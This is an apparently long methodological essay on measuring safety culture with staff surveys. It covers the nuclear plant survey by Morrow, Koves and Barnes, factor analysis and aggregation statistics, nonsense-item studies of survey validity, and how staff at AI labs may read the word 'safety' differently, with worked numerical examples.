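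Kane's argument-based approach matches the evidence for a measure to the intended use of its scores. The developer writes out the inferences and assumptions that lead from people's answers to a conclusion or decision, and critics judge whether the chain is complete, coherent and plausible. Shepard's 1993 review similarly starts from the question "What does a testing practice claim to do?" Suppose a lab wants to use survey scores to choose which teams its internal auditors visit first. The lab has to assume that staff answer fairly candidly, that gaps between teams are larger than chance would produce, and that low-scoring teams skip safety checks more often. Auditors can test the last assumption within a few months, and a mistake means a wasted visit. A regulator who wanted to rank companies by the same scores would need far more evidence, because the ranking also assumes that staff at different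 companies use the scale in the same way and are equally free to criticize their employer.

Kane's approach requires less theory than a full network, which is an advantage in a young field, but a researcher using it can leave out the assumption that is false. Messick gives an example from Kane's own analysis of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions but did not ask whether skill in one part of algebra should make up for weakness in another, as it does when marks are added up. Safety surveys usually average their answers too, so a lab with superb training and a habit of overruling its testers could get the same score as a lab that is mediocre at both.

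## A safety culture survey of American nuclear plants: its factors and its correlates

American nuclear plants, like AI developers, have almost no serious accidents that a measure of safety culture could predict. But the plants, unlike AI developers, are numerous and similar to one another, and they keep detailed records of small failures. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) used those records to test a survey at nearly every plant in the country. Morrow and Barnes worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The three predicted that plants with better survey scores would do better on eleven indicators, both in the year of the survey and in the year after. They expected correlations of about 0.20 to 0.30 in size.

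### The survey

INPO drafted the questionnaire from its own principles of safety culture, and the NRC added items from research and other industries. The final version had 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7 or answered that they did not know.

In the summer of 2010, a contractor invited 6,333 people to take the survey, choosing about 100 at random from each site. Of these, 3,031 (48 per cent) responded and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The usable answers came from 63 sites, 97 per cent of the industry. One of the two missing sites was busy with another survey, and an administrator left out the other by mistake.

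Koves and Barnes presented early results to an NRC advisory committee later that year. The committee's chairman worried that people who chose to answer might differ from those who did not. Koves accepted the concern but said that INPO surveys with much higher response rates had produced similar correlations. Barnes added that the response rate would matter more for judging a single plant.

### How factor analysis works

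Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that can account for the correlations among many items. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff answer two questions about raising concerns and two about training. The questions in each pair correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.25 with each question in the other pair. Principal components analysis, the version that Morrow and colleagues started with, gives every dimension an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for when each item contributes 1. The two largest here are

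general dimension: 1 + 0.60 + (2 × 0.25) = 2.10
concerns versus training: 1 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.25) = 1.10

The remaining two dimensions have eigenvalues of 0.40 each, so the four eigenvalues add up to 4, the number of items. The general dimension accounts for 2.10 / 4, or about 53 per cent, of the variance.

A loading is the correlation between an item and a dimension. All four items load 0.72 on the general dimension. On the second dimension, the items about concerns load 0.52 and those about training load −0.52. Researchers usually "rotate" such a result to express the same information in dimensions that are easier to name. Rotation here produces a concerns factor and a training factor, and each item loads 0.88 on its own factor and 0.14 on the other.

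Deciding how many factors to keep takes judgement. One common rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a factor accounts for more variance than a single item. If the correlations between the pairs were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the second eigenvalue would fall to 0.90 and the rule would keep only one factor. Researchers also plot the eigenvalues and look for a sharp drop, or compare them with eigenvalues from random data.

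Morrow and colleagues kept nine factors that they could interpret, which together accounted for 58 per cent of the variance. The software groups the items, but people have to decide what the items in a group have in common, which Koves told the NRC committee was "a judgment thing". After dropping 50 items that were confusing, repetitive or weakly related to the rest, they had these factors:

- management commitment to safety (20 items)
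- safety communication (7)
- willingness to raise concerns (6)
- supervisor responsibility (6)
- questioning attitude, meaning that staff notice and report conditions that could affect safety (6)
- decision-making (5)
- prioritizing safety over production (4)
- training quality (3)
- personal responsibility for safety (3)

The researchers found the factors using a random half of the respondents, then tested them on the other half with confirmatory factor analysis. In this technique, researchers specify in advance which survey items belong to which factor, then check how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations. One index of misfit was 0.05, which is good, but the comparative fit index was 0.88, below the usual minimum of 0.90.

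Other surveys have produced different numbers of factors. In *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations*, Lee obtained 28 factors from 120 items at three stations. In *Further Validation of Safety Culture Measurement Tool for Improving Safety*, Sherry (2018) used ten subscales for a railroad. The number depends heavily on which questions are included, so a survey with no questions about deadlines cannot produce a deadline factor, even if deadlines are important.

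### What the general factor might be

Eight of the nine factors, all but personal responsibility, correlated with one another at between 0.64 and 0.93. Barnes compared this to intelligence testing, where people who do well on verbal problems also tend to do well on numerical ones. Psychologists call what the tests share the *g* factor, and Barnes thought a "general safety culture thing" similarly lay behind the survey answers.

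The correlations do not show what this general factor is. If two items load 0.7 and 0.6 on a single common factor, they will correlate 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 whether that factor is safety culture or fondness for the employer. Some of the original items would fit either interpretation, such as those asking whether station leaders treat people with dignity and respect and whether staffing levels are adequate. Koves had also avoided negatively worded items, out of a reasonable worry that an odd result on one might reflect only its wording. But when every statement is favourable, respondents who tend to agree with statements regardless of content will raise all the correlations.

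General goodwill can also hide real distinctions. In the four-item example, it could raise the correlations between the pairs from 0.25 to 0.35, and the separate factors for concerns and training would then disappear. Morrow and colleagues did not measure job satisfaction or loyalty, so they cannot separate safety culture from goodwill.

Personal responsibility, by contrast, correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with the other factors. Its items were about the respondent instead of the plant, for example "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. Hardly anyone at a nuclear plant will disagree with such a statement, so we learn little about the plant from the answers.

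### From individual answers to a group score

The plant records describe whole sites, so Morrow and colleagues had to average individual survey answers by site. An average can hide disagreement. If everyone on one team answers 4, while half of another team answers 1 and the other half answers 7, both teams average 4, even though nobody on the second team gave that answer.

Researchers therefore check how far members of a group agree. A common index is

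r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected from random answers)

On a 7-point scale where every answer is equally likely, the expected variance is 4. A team whose answers have a variance of 1 would score 0.75.

Groups must also differ from one another. The intraclass correlation ICC(1) is the share of the variance in individual answers that lies between groups. ICC(2) is the reliability of a group's average, and it rises with the number of respondents per group, k:

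ICC(2) = k × ICC(1) / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1)]

Morrow and colleagues report that ICC(2) passed 0.70, the usual minimum, for the overall score and four of the nine factors. Their analysis of variance gives F ratios, which compare the variation between sites with the variation within them. The overall score had an F of 3.71, which implies an ICC(2) of 1 − 1/3.71 = 0.73 and an ICC(1) of only about 0.06. So about 94 per cent of the variance was among people at the same site, and the site averages were usable only because each combined about 46 people. By the same formula, ICC(2) was 0.80 for management commitment, 0.62 for questioning attitude and 0.30 for personal responsibility. On these figures, management commitment is the only factor clearly above 0.70.

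Inside a company, the team is the more natural unit. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2017), in *The Development and Validation of a Cross-Industry Safety Climate Measure*, asked whether safety climate behaves the same way in individuals and in workgroups. They collected 1,504 items from 62 existing questionnaires, sorted the usable ones into seven themes, such as leaders' commitment and safety training, and reduced them to 30. They excluded statements about the respondent's own beliefs, a rule that would have removed the nuclear survey's items on personal responsibility. They then gave the questionnaire to workers at a Chilean mine, a US refinery and a US petrochemical company, and analysed responses from about 1,250 people in 186 workgroups.

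ICC(1) was 0.22, much higher than at the nuclear plants, perhaps because people who share a supervisor also share much of their experience. ICC(2) was 0.65 even though the groups averaged fewer than seven people. The median index of agreement was at least 0.97, which sounds nearly perfect, but the version of the index for several items rises with their number. With 30 items, an agreement of 0.5 on each is enough:

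(30 × 0.5) / (30 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.97

A model with seven factors under one general factor fitted the individual answers well (comparative fit index 0.96) and the workgroup averages acceptably (0.90). This similarity is some evidence that the structure does not just reflect individual temperament, since averaging cancels out much of the difference between cheerful and gloomy people. It does not rule out goodwill toward the employer, which a whole team can share.

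Beus and colleagues also expected climate to be more strongly related to self-reported incidents at the workgroup level than at the individual level. They estimated that the relation was 1.85 times as strong at the workgroup level, but with a standard error of 0.53 they could not rule out equal strength. They concluded that the relation was best described as identical at the two levels, but the data are also compatible with a relation more than twice as strong at the workgroup level, so the question is still open.

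### The eleven indicators

The table gives the correlation across sites between the overall survey score and each indicator. Higher values of every indicator are worse, so Morrow and colleagues predicted negative correlations throughout. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Indicator | 2010, same year | 2011, year after |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams (immediate reactor shutdowns) | −0.37* | −0.27* |
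| Allegations: safety concerns that plant staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that inspectors traced to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Those findings that concerned human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Those findings that concerned spotting and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring weaknesses that the plant had not dealt with to the NRC's satisfaction | −0.23 | −0.26* |
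| Level of NRC oversight, from 1 to 5 | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Industrial accidents among staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the 22 correlations, 21 have the predicted sign and 13 are significant. They average −0.26 for 2010 and −0.27 for 2011, within the predicted range. Scrams (reactor shutdowns), chemical impurities and inspectors' findings about spotting and fixing problems were significantly related to the survey results in both years. The results for scrams and impurities are more persuasive than those for inspectors' findings, which are themselves partly judgements about culture.

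The prediction about industrial accidents failed, although accidents are the criterion researchers normally use. Morrow and colleagues suggest that accident rates are less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the other indicators are. They may well be right, since a sprained back and a reactor fault have different causes, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs testing on new data. If the explanation is right, a researcher who checked the survey only against injuries would have rejected a useful measure.

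With only 63 sites, each correlation is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.37 runs from about −0.57 to −0.13. Testing many indicators adds uncertainty, because about one in twenty tests will be significant by chance even when nothing is related. A strict correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the 22 tests, so a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.38 to be significant. Only the correlations with all inspection findings in 2010 and chemical impurities in 2011 reach it. Morrow and colleagues also correlated each of the nine factors with every indicator, which adds another 198 tests.

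The strict correction probably understates the evidence. If every true correlation were −0.26, about 12 of the 22 tests would be expected to reach significance with 63 sites, and 13 did. The results are therefore consistent with a modest correlation between safety culture and every indicator, and there is little point in explaining why a particular one was significant in one year and not the other. Morrow and colleagues suggest, for example, that sites with weak safety cultures accumulate problems until the NRC steps in a year later. But the correlation with oversight grew only from −0.23 to −0.30, which is well within chance variation.

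The eleven indicators also overlap, so they offer less evidence than eleven independent measures would. The findings about human performance and about fixing problems add up to the total in the row above them, and the recurring weaknesses come from the same inspections. All 22 correlations use the same 63 survey averages, so a few unusual plants could affect many of them. One site had 66 allegations in 2010, when the average was six. The chairman of the NRC committee objected that a single plant could produce a correlation with scrams, because almost every plant had none. The published data weaken this objection, because the 2010 scram rate averaged about one per 7,000 hours of operation and reached 5.1 at one site.

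Morrow and colleagues then used all nine factors at once to predict each indicator. The factors jointly accounted for 52 per cent of the variance in 2010 allegations, but this overstates their predictive power. With only 63 sites, nine predictors unrelated to the indicator would account for about 15 per cent of the variance by chance. A standard adjustment for this lowers the figure for allegations to 43 per cent and the figures for several of the 2011 indicators to zero or below.

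The 2010 records cover the whole year, so some of the shutdowns and inspections came before the survey and could have lowered respondents' opinions of their plant. The 2011 records all come after the survey, but a badly run plant may have low scores and poor records two years in a row without either causing the other. The simple correlations with the 2011 records do not control for a site's 2010 record.

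A member of the NRC committee recalled taking part in earlier studies that looked for such correlations and did not find them. Koves said that an older INPO analysis had found none either, and blamed the way INPO had analysed the survey. The 2014 paper alone therefore gives too favourable a picture of the record.

The study gives moderate support to the claim that staff answers reflect how well a plant runs, but weaker support to the claim that they reflect safety culture in particular, because staff may simply rate a well-run plant more favorably.

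### One score or several

Morrow and colleagues averaged 60 items into an overall score. This score is open to Sherratt and colleagues' objection that a collection of parts is not necessarily the whole. *The Science of Safety Culture*, a leaflet from the same group at the Construction Safety Research Alliance, tells companies that safety culture can never be a percentage or a ranking. Companies still like single numbers. Probst (2019) describes a tool that combines 37 indicators of safety climate into one score for a construction firm to compare with other firms' scores.

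Beus and colleagues compared three models of their items: one factor, seven separate factors, and seven factors under a general one. The single-factor model fitted worst. The other two fitted almost equally well, and Beus and colleagues chose the one with a general factor because it suited the theory of climate and explained why the seven factors were so highly correlated. On this view, the items are signs of one underlying attribute, and the total score estimates it.

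This answers the objection to adding up scores at all, but only if the general factor is real and measures safety. The fit of the models could not show that the factor is real, and it may reflect goodwill rather than safety. The critics also concede much of the point, because the same leaflet recommends validated climate surveys, which normally average their items too.

An overall score can also hide useful information. In the nuclear study, questioning attitude correlated −0.41 with allegations in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011, compared with −0.21 and −0.36 for the overall score. Koves told the NRC committee that a scale for "passive culture" in an older survey had likewise been the best predictor. But choosing the best factor after seeing the results is risky. Training quality had the strongest correlation with scrams in 2010, at −0.46, but its correlation was only −0.09 a year later. It is sensible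 to publish the overall score alongside the factor scores, and to treat a striking result for one factor as a prediction to test in the next survey.

### A factor analysis of AI lab staff

A search of preprints from January 2025 onwards found no factor analysis of a safety culture survey among AI lab staff, though it would miss journal articles, company reports and unpublished lab work. The nearest match, *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), surveyed people in the AI community about topics such as belonging and microaggressions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats "risk culture" and "speak-up culture" as separate criteria, and gives xAI 50 per cent for the first and 75 per cent for the second. But those scores are based on xAI's published safety framework, so they cannot show whether its staff distinguish between the two.

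The nuclear survey suggests which factors to expect. The items below are illustrations, and nobody has tested them.

| Expected factor | Possible item | Closest nuclear factor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety against launch dates | Leaders here postpone a launch if a serious problem is still open | Prioritizing safety; decision-making |
| Raising concerns | People here can oppose a launch without harming their careers | Willingness to raise concerns |
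| Questioning attitude | My team looks for reasons why a reassuring test result might be wrong | Questioning attitude |
| Resources | My team has enough time and computing power for safety tests | Management commitment |
| Immediate manager | My manager supports people who stop a risky experiment | Supervisor responsibility |
| Knowledge of hazards | People on my team know which dangerous capabilities our models have | Training quality |

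These factors should correlate with one another but remain distinct. If the items about launches and careers instead grouped with items about pay and pride in the company, the survey would probably be measuring goodwill toward it.

The number of staff a lab would need to survey depends on how much its teams differ. If they differ as much as Beus and colleagues' workgroups did, nine respondents per team would give averages with a reliability of about 0.72. Sixty such teams would supply 540 respondents, enough to look for factors in one half and confirm them in the other, since Beus and colleagues used groups of 333 and 229. At the nuclear response rate of 48 per cent, the lab would have to invite about 1,125 people. If teams differed as little as the nuclear sites did, each would need nearly 40 respondents, and few teams are that large. Even with reliable averages, a survey of sixty teams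 would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30 with some record of conduct. An 80 per cent chance would take about 85 teams.

There are reasons to doubt that the nuclear factors would reappear at AI developers. Reactor staff work with written procedures and a well-understood hazard, and Koves agreed that nearly all of them had probably seen INPO's principles before they took the survey. The items may have clustered partly because the industry had taught staff which ideas go together. AI researchers have no common training of this kind, and many write the procedures for their own experiments. Some items, such as those about safety equipment and housekeeping in Beus and colleagues' questionnaire, would lose their meaning.

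AREVA, a nuclear company, repeated the survey in its fuel division with almost the same questionnaire, and 673 people completed nearly all of it. Management's behaviour was again the largest factor, but Koves told the NRC committee that the factors were "a little muddier" and took more interpretation. A committee member suggested that this was because jobs in the division varied more than jobs at a reactor. Koves wondered whether it was because everyone worked for one organization.

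Koves's explanation would apply to any survey of a single AI lab. Answers about management can differ across 63 nuclear sites because the managers differ, but everyone inside one lab has the same chief executive. Differences in what staff say about the top leadership therefore reflect their vantage points and loyalties more than what the leaders do. A factor called "leadership commitment" might then measure little more than how much staff like the chief executive.

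Scales can also lose their reliability in a new setting. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026) adapted two validated questionnaires for a global company, and the scale on careful use of email had an internal consistency of only 0.41, below the usual minimum of 0.70. A lab that borrowed the nuclear items should therefore check whether the same loadings fit its researchers, engineers and policy staff. If they do not, a difference between the average scores of a research team and a policy team could result solely from the teams reading the questions differently.

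## What respondents mean by safety: nonsense survey items and AI lab staff

A survey can pass the usual statistical checks even if its key word means nothing. Andrew Maul, a measurement specialist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed this in 2017 with three studies. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) describes and extends them.

Maul started with the psychologist Carol Dweck's growth mindset scale, eight statements about whether people can change how intelligent they are. In the first study, 400 people answered a version that replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. O. Quine invented for an argument about translation. One item read "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The instructions asked for gut feelings and told people not to look up unfamiliar words. Maul then removed the remaining clues.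 Respondents in the second study rated scrambled Latin filler text, and those in the third saw item numbers with no statements.

| What respondents saw | Internal consistency (alpha) | Shared variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Dweck's statements with "gavagai" | 0.91 | 99% (two factors) |
| Latin filler text | 0.96 | 92% (one factor) |
| A number and no statement | 0.96 | 98% (one factor) |

Most researchers would be pleased with any of these rows. Alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with one another, r̄:

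α = k × r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

With eight items, an alpha of 0.91 requires an average correlation of about 0.56. Nothing in the formula refers to what the items say.

The gavagai scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on Dweck's original scale, and 0.09 with each of the personality traits agreeableness and openness. A researcher who collects correlations first and explains them later could have presented all three as evidence of validity. Maul concluded that researchers should expect good-looking statistics like these from survey data by default, so such statistics are weak evidence that a survey measures anything.

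### Why nonsense looks reliable

Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, agreed with most of Maul's recommendations but doubted that his respondents' answers were about nothing. Each person might have taken "gavagai" to mean a trait of their own choosing and then answered eight nearly identical questions the same way. Interchangeable items will always score well on these statistics, however each person reads them. Rhemtulla and colleagues expected items picked at random from different questionnaires to do much worse.

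Arias et al. tested this explanation by repeating the gavagai study with 610 American adults and asking them afterwards what, if anything, they had taken the word to mean.

| Reading of "gavagai" | People | Alpha | Correlation with the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Various other meanings | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| No meaning | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

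The 310 people with various other meanings are the most instructive group. Their alpha was 0.94 because each person stuck to one meaning, and alpha cannot detect that the meanings differed from person to person. (People gave their interpretations at the end, after they had also answered the original scale, so some may have made one up when asked. But if they all had, it would be hard to explain why the groups differed so much.)

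Respondents' attempts to interpret the word can't be the whole explanation, because the Latin text and the blank items gave them almost nothing to interpret. Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit", described them. A one-factor model fitted the answers almost perfectly, with a comparative fit index of 0.99, compared with 0.85 for a set of real adjectives about extraversion and 0.88 for the survey of American nuclear plants. The nuclear model had far more items to fit, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. But a model that sorted people into three unordered groups fitted the invented adjectives even better, so the apparent dimension was a mixture of habits for answering meaningless questions. About half the people scattered their answers, 41 per cent mostly chose "very inaccurate", and 8 per cent stayed near the midpoint.

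Seven sensible but unrelated statements in the same study showed no factor, as Rhemtulla and colleagues had predicted. Maul's conclusion therefore seems too strong for questionnaires with varied content, but right for those that repeat the same question. Safety questionnaires are often closer to the second kind, with several slightly reworded versions of the statement that leaders care about safety.

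### The meanings of "safety" at AI developers

"Safety" has so many meanings at an AI lab that staff answering a survey have to choose one, much as respondents did with the nonsense word "gavagai". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". The negative impacts it lists range from scams and censorship to rising inequality and irrecoverable harm to humanity, and the safeguards include information security and training models to be reliable.

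Staff describe safety more narrowly, and their accounts differ. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer who left the company in 2025 recalled more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), than to theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, did quite different work under the name of safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they mention tests for misalignment, research on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

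*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind's statement that its framework for severe risks complements Google's existing "AI responsibility and safety practices". Similarly, a Google employee who rates "our safety practices" could be thinking of either the framework or those existing practices.

Published definitions don't settle what safety includes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm, which would exclude much of the deliberate misuse on OpenAI's list. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is not part of safety, because it concerns whether a system does what people intend, and people can intend harmful things.

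For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked people who build software on existing models an open question about "AI safety". People with broadly similar jobs gave noticeably different answers. One developer talked about offensive or illegal answers, another about privacy and made-up facts, and a third about jailbreaks, data theft, bugs and racist output. These interviews don't show what frontier lab staff think, and the interviewers steered people who brought up superintelligence back to technical failures.

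At OpenAI, some of the disagreement is about what counts as safe conduct. The company treats iterative deployment as a safety practice, which means gradually releasing stronger models to learn from their use. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges the divide, and calls the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" that people in the field read as a setback or a chance to learn, depending on how they expected AI to progress. OpenAI also now presents its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 as a product of an older view of AI progress, and its former policy lead Miles Brundage has accused it of rewriting history, as Fortune (2025) reported. Two employees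 could therefore agree on the facts of a launch and still disagree about whether it was safe.

### The same score for different reasons

Suppose two teams rate the statement "On my team, safety comes before launch dates" from 1 to 7. One team builds chatbot features and thinks mostly of content filtering. The other evaluates new models and thinks mostly of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons. Each team's answer is an average of its views on the two subjects, weighted by how much each comes to mind. (The figures are invented.)

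| | Chatbot team | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of content filtering on the team | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Priority of dangerous-capability tests on the team | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Weight on filtering when staff read "safety" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer to the general statement | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The chatbot team's answer is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 5.2, and the evaluation team's is 0.1 × 4.3 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 5.2. A board that wanted to know about catastrophic risks would see no difference between the teams, although they are 2.8 points apart on that subject.

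Comparisons over time are also misleading. If the lab cuts dangerous-capability testing and both teams lower their rating of it by one point, the chatbot team's answer falls to 5.1 and the evaluation team's to 4.3. The board might conclude that only the evaluation team had a problem.

### Asking people what they had in mind

To answer a survey question, people have to understand it, recall something relevant, form a judgement and match it to one of the options. Evidence about these steps is called response-process evidence, and researchers rarely report it. Wolf's 2022 dissertation, *Validity and Validation*, cites a review of 283 published tests in which 76 per cent came with a reliability coefficient and 1.8 per cent with response-process evidence.

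The standard way to collect it is the cognitive interview, in which respondents explain how they arrived at an answer. Wolf turned the interview into a written procedure that several researchers can apply in the same way. These probes adapt it to a safety item:

| Probe | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Answer | Which option would you choose? |
| Key term | What does "safety" mean in this statement? |
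| Whole item | What is this statement asking, in your own words? |
| Reason | What event or habit were you thinking of when you chose your answer? |
| Open | What is unclear here, and how would you change it? |

Before collecting any answers, the researchers write down what they intend the item to mean. Wolf's team did not do this for one of its items and ended up arguing over the meaning. Five people then answer the probes. At least two researchers read each person's answers as a whole and code the item as understood, likely understood, likely not understood, not understood or impossible to judge. They compare codes, reword the item if necessary and try it on five new people. Wolf tentatively recommends continuing until twenty people have answered the final wording, and keeping the item if at least 80 per cent of them understood or likely understood it.

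The probe about reasons is worth the extra time. Wolf's team tested a statement about having had an experience of love or compassion that stood out from all others. One woman defined the terms well and paraphrased the statement correctly, but she had not been thinking of a particular event. When she described her experience, she wrote that she felt intense love all the time.

AI researchers may also define safety one way and use the word another. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many of them would probably agree that the field covers all harms from AI, yet people often treat work on bias or misinformation as marginal to it. A lab that only asks staff to define safety may therefore get broad, uncontroversial definitions that have little to do with how staff answer the survey.

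Twenty people is a small sample. If 16 of them understand an item, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all staff who would understand it runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. Wolf also recommends repeating the procedure for each culture that a survey will compare. At a lab, the equivalent groups might be research, product and policy staff. Wolf's participants took about three minutes per item and saw three items each. At that rate, testing twelve items with 20 people per item in each of three groups would take 240 nine-minute sessions, or 36 hours of staff time, plus the time spent on discarded wordings. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare that time.

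### Naming a concrete situation

The simplest remedy is to avoid the word "safety". After their interviews, Gao and colleagues surveyed 86 practitioners about specific failures without using the general term. A lab could replace "Safety comes first here" with "In the past six months, my team released a model or feature before finishing its tests for help with building weapons". Respondents could answer yes, no, don't know or not applicable. Similar items could cover failures to catch self-harm content or weak protection against model theft.

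Each concrete item covers less ground, so a questionnaire needs more of them, and together they will probably look worse statistically. Six rewordings of one idea with an average correlation of 0.60 have an alpha of 0.90, while six items about different hazards with an average correlation of 0.25 have an alpha of 0.67, just under the usual minimum of 0.70. A researcher who deletes items until alpha reaches that minimum could delete the ones that are informative to the board.

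### Scenarios that fix the scale

Even when two people have the same situation in mind, one person's 5 may be another's 3. *Current Challenges, New Developments, and Future Directions in Scale Construction* recommends anchoring vignettes for ambiguous response options. These are short scenarios that everyone rates on the same scale as their own team. For example:

- **Scenario L:** Two days before a launch, a model fails a test for help with building weapons. The team launches on time and schedules a fix.
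- **Scenario H:** The same model fails the same test. The team postpones the launch until the model passes.

Suppose Ana and Ben both give their own team a 5 for how it handles failed tests. Ana gives scenario L a 2 and scenario H a 6, so she places her team between the two. Ben gives scenario L a 5 and scenario H a 7, so he rates his team the same as the team in L, which launches with a failed test. The researcher replaces the raw answers with positions relative to the scenarios: 1 for below L, 2 for level with L, 3 for between L and H, 4 for level with H and 5 for above H. Ana's answer becomes a 3 and Ben's becomes a 2.

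The method assumes that people judge the scenarios as strictly as they judge their own team, and that everyone understands the scenarios the same way. Loyal staff may well be stricter with an imaginary team than with their own. Some respondents will also rank the scenarios in the reverse of the intended order, and the researcher shouldn't dismiss all of them as careless. An employee who believes that early release makes AI safer might sincerely prefer a version of L in which the team launches to a few users and watches closely. Rescaling can't correct for this, because the employee disagrees with the survey's author about what good safety practice is.

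### Testing whether items work alike across teams

Researchers can also look for differences in interpretation in the answers themselves. Tests of measurement invariance start from a model of each item:

answer = intercept + loading × safety culture + error

An item's loading is how much the answer rises when safety culture improves by one unit, and its intercept is the expected answer when safety culture is at zero on the model's scale. The researcher fits the model to two groups, such as research and product staff, in three steps. The first step requires only that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. The second adds equal loadings, and the third adds equal intercepts. If the fit gets clearly worse at the second or third step (a common rule is a fall of more than 0.01 in the comparative fit index), at least one item works differently in the two groups.

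Only the last step justifies comparing average scores. For example, the item "My team has enough computing power for safety tests" could have a loading of 1 in both groups but an intercept of 4.0 for product staff and 3.4 for researchers, because researchers' experiments need more computing power. If safety culture is one unit above zero in both groups, product staff will average 5.0 and researchers 4.4. The 0.6 gap comes entirely from the intercepts, not from a difference in culture. An analyst can drop the item or, if enough other items have equal intercepts, let this item's intercept differ between groups.

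These tests are good at catching a single odd item, but they can miss a word that two groups read differently in every item. In the study by Arias et al., some people read "gavagai" as intelligence and others as personality, yet alpha was 0.97 in both groups, and one main factor accounted for 95 and 94 per cent of the shared variance. If product staff read "safety" as filtering throughout and researchers read it as preventing catastrophe, their answers could have the same structure too.

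The two gavagai groups did differ in how strongly their answers correlated with a scale whose meaning was clear, 0.94 against 0.65. A lab can likewise include a few concrete items alongside the general ones and correlate the two within each group. If the general score correlates with the filtering items among product staff and with the weapons-testing items among researchers, the groups mean different things by "safety", and their general scores are not comparable.

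### Fear of being identified

Staff who understand every question may still not answer honestly. Korbak and colleagues wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and left everyone "guessing where the line is". OpenAI denies punishing them for outspokenness and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). For a survey, what the remaining staff believe about the firings matters more than which account is right.

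Financial pressure can also affect how staff answer. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's 2024 account of OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred former employees for life from criticizing the company. Those who refused to sign could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI later backed away from these terms. Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that could impede people from publicly raising safety concerns. A difference in survey scores between two companies could partly reflect how much their staff think they have to lose.

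Fear of speaking up can make a survey rank teams in the wrong order. Suppose teams C and D have nine members each, and honest answers would average 3.5 on team C and 3.0 on team D. Nobody on team C is afraid, but six people on team D raise their answers by two points out of fear. Team D's average becomes 3.0 + (6 × 2) / 9, or about 4.3, which is higher than team C's. Fear of speaking up is a sign of a poor safety culture, yet here it improves the score. Frightened people may also skip the survey, which has a similar effect.

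Job title and length of service may be enough to identify someone on a team of nine, even if respondents are promised anonymity. To reduce this risk, an outside organization can hold the answers, ask for as few personal details as possible and withhold results for very small groups. Written probes need extra care because colleagues may recognize a person's writing style or the incident they describe.

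For the most sensitive questions, researchers can use randomized response. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" reveals anything, but the researcher can still estimate the true share:

true share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

If 62 per cent of 500 employees say yes to "I have kept quiet about a safety problem because I feared the consequences", the estimated share who have actually done so is 24 per cent, give or take about 9 points. The method is useless for a single team, because random variation in the coin flips would obscure the real answers. It also works only if people trust it enough to follow the instructions.

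A lab can also estimate how much fear distorts its ordinary survey. It could randomly assign half the staff to a version run by the lab and half to one run by an outside body that never shares individual answers. If the first group scores 0.5 points higher, fear has raised the lab's results by roughly that much or more, because some staff will not have trusted the outside body either.

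## Comparing surveys, interviews and behavioural records of the same culture

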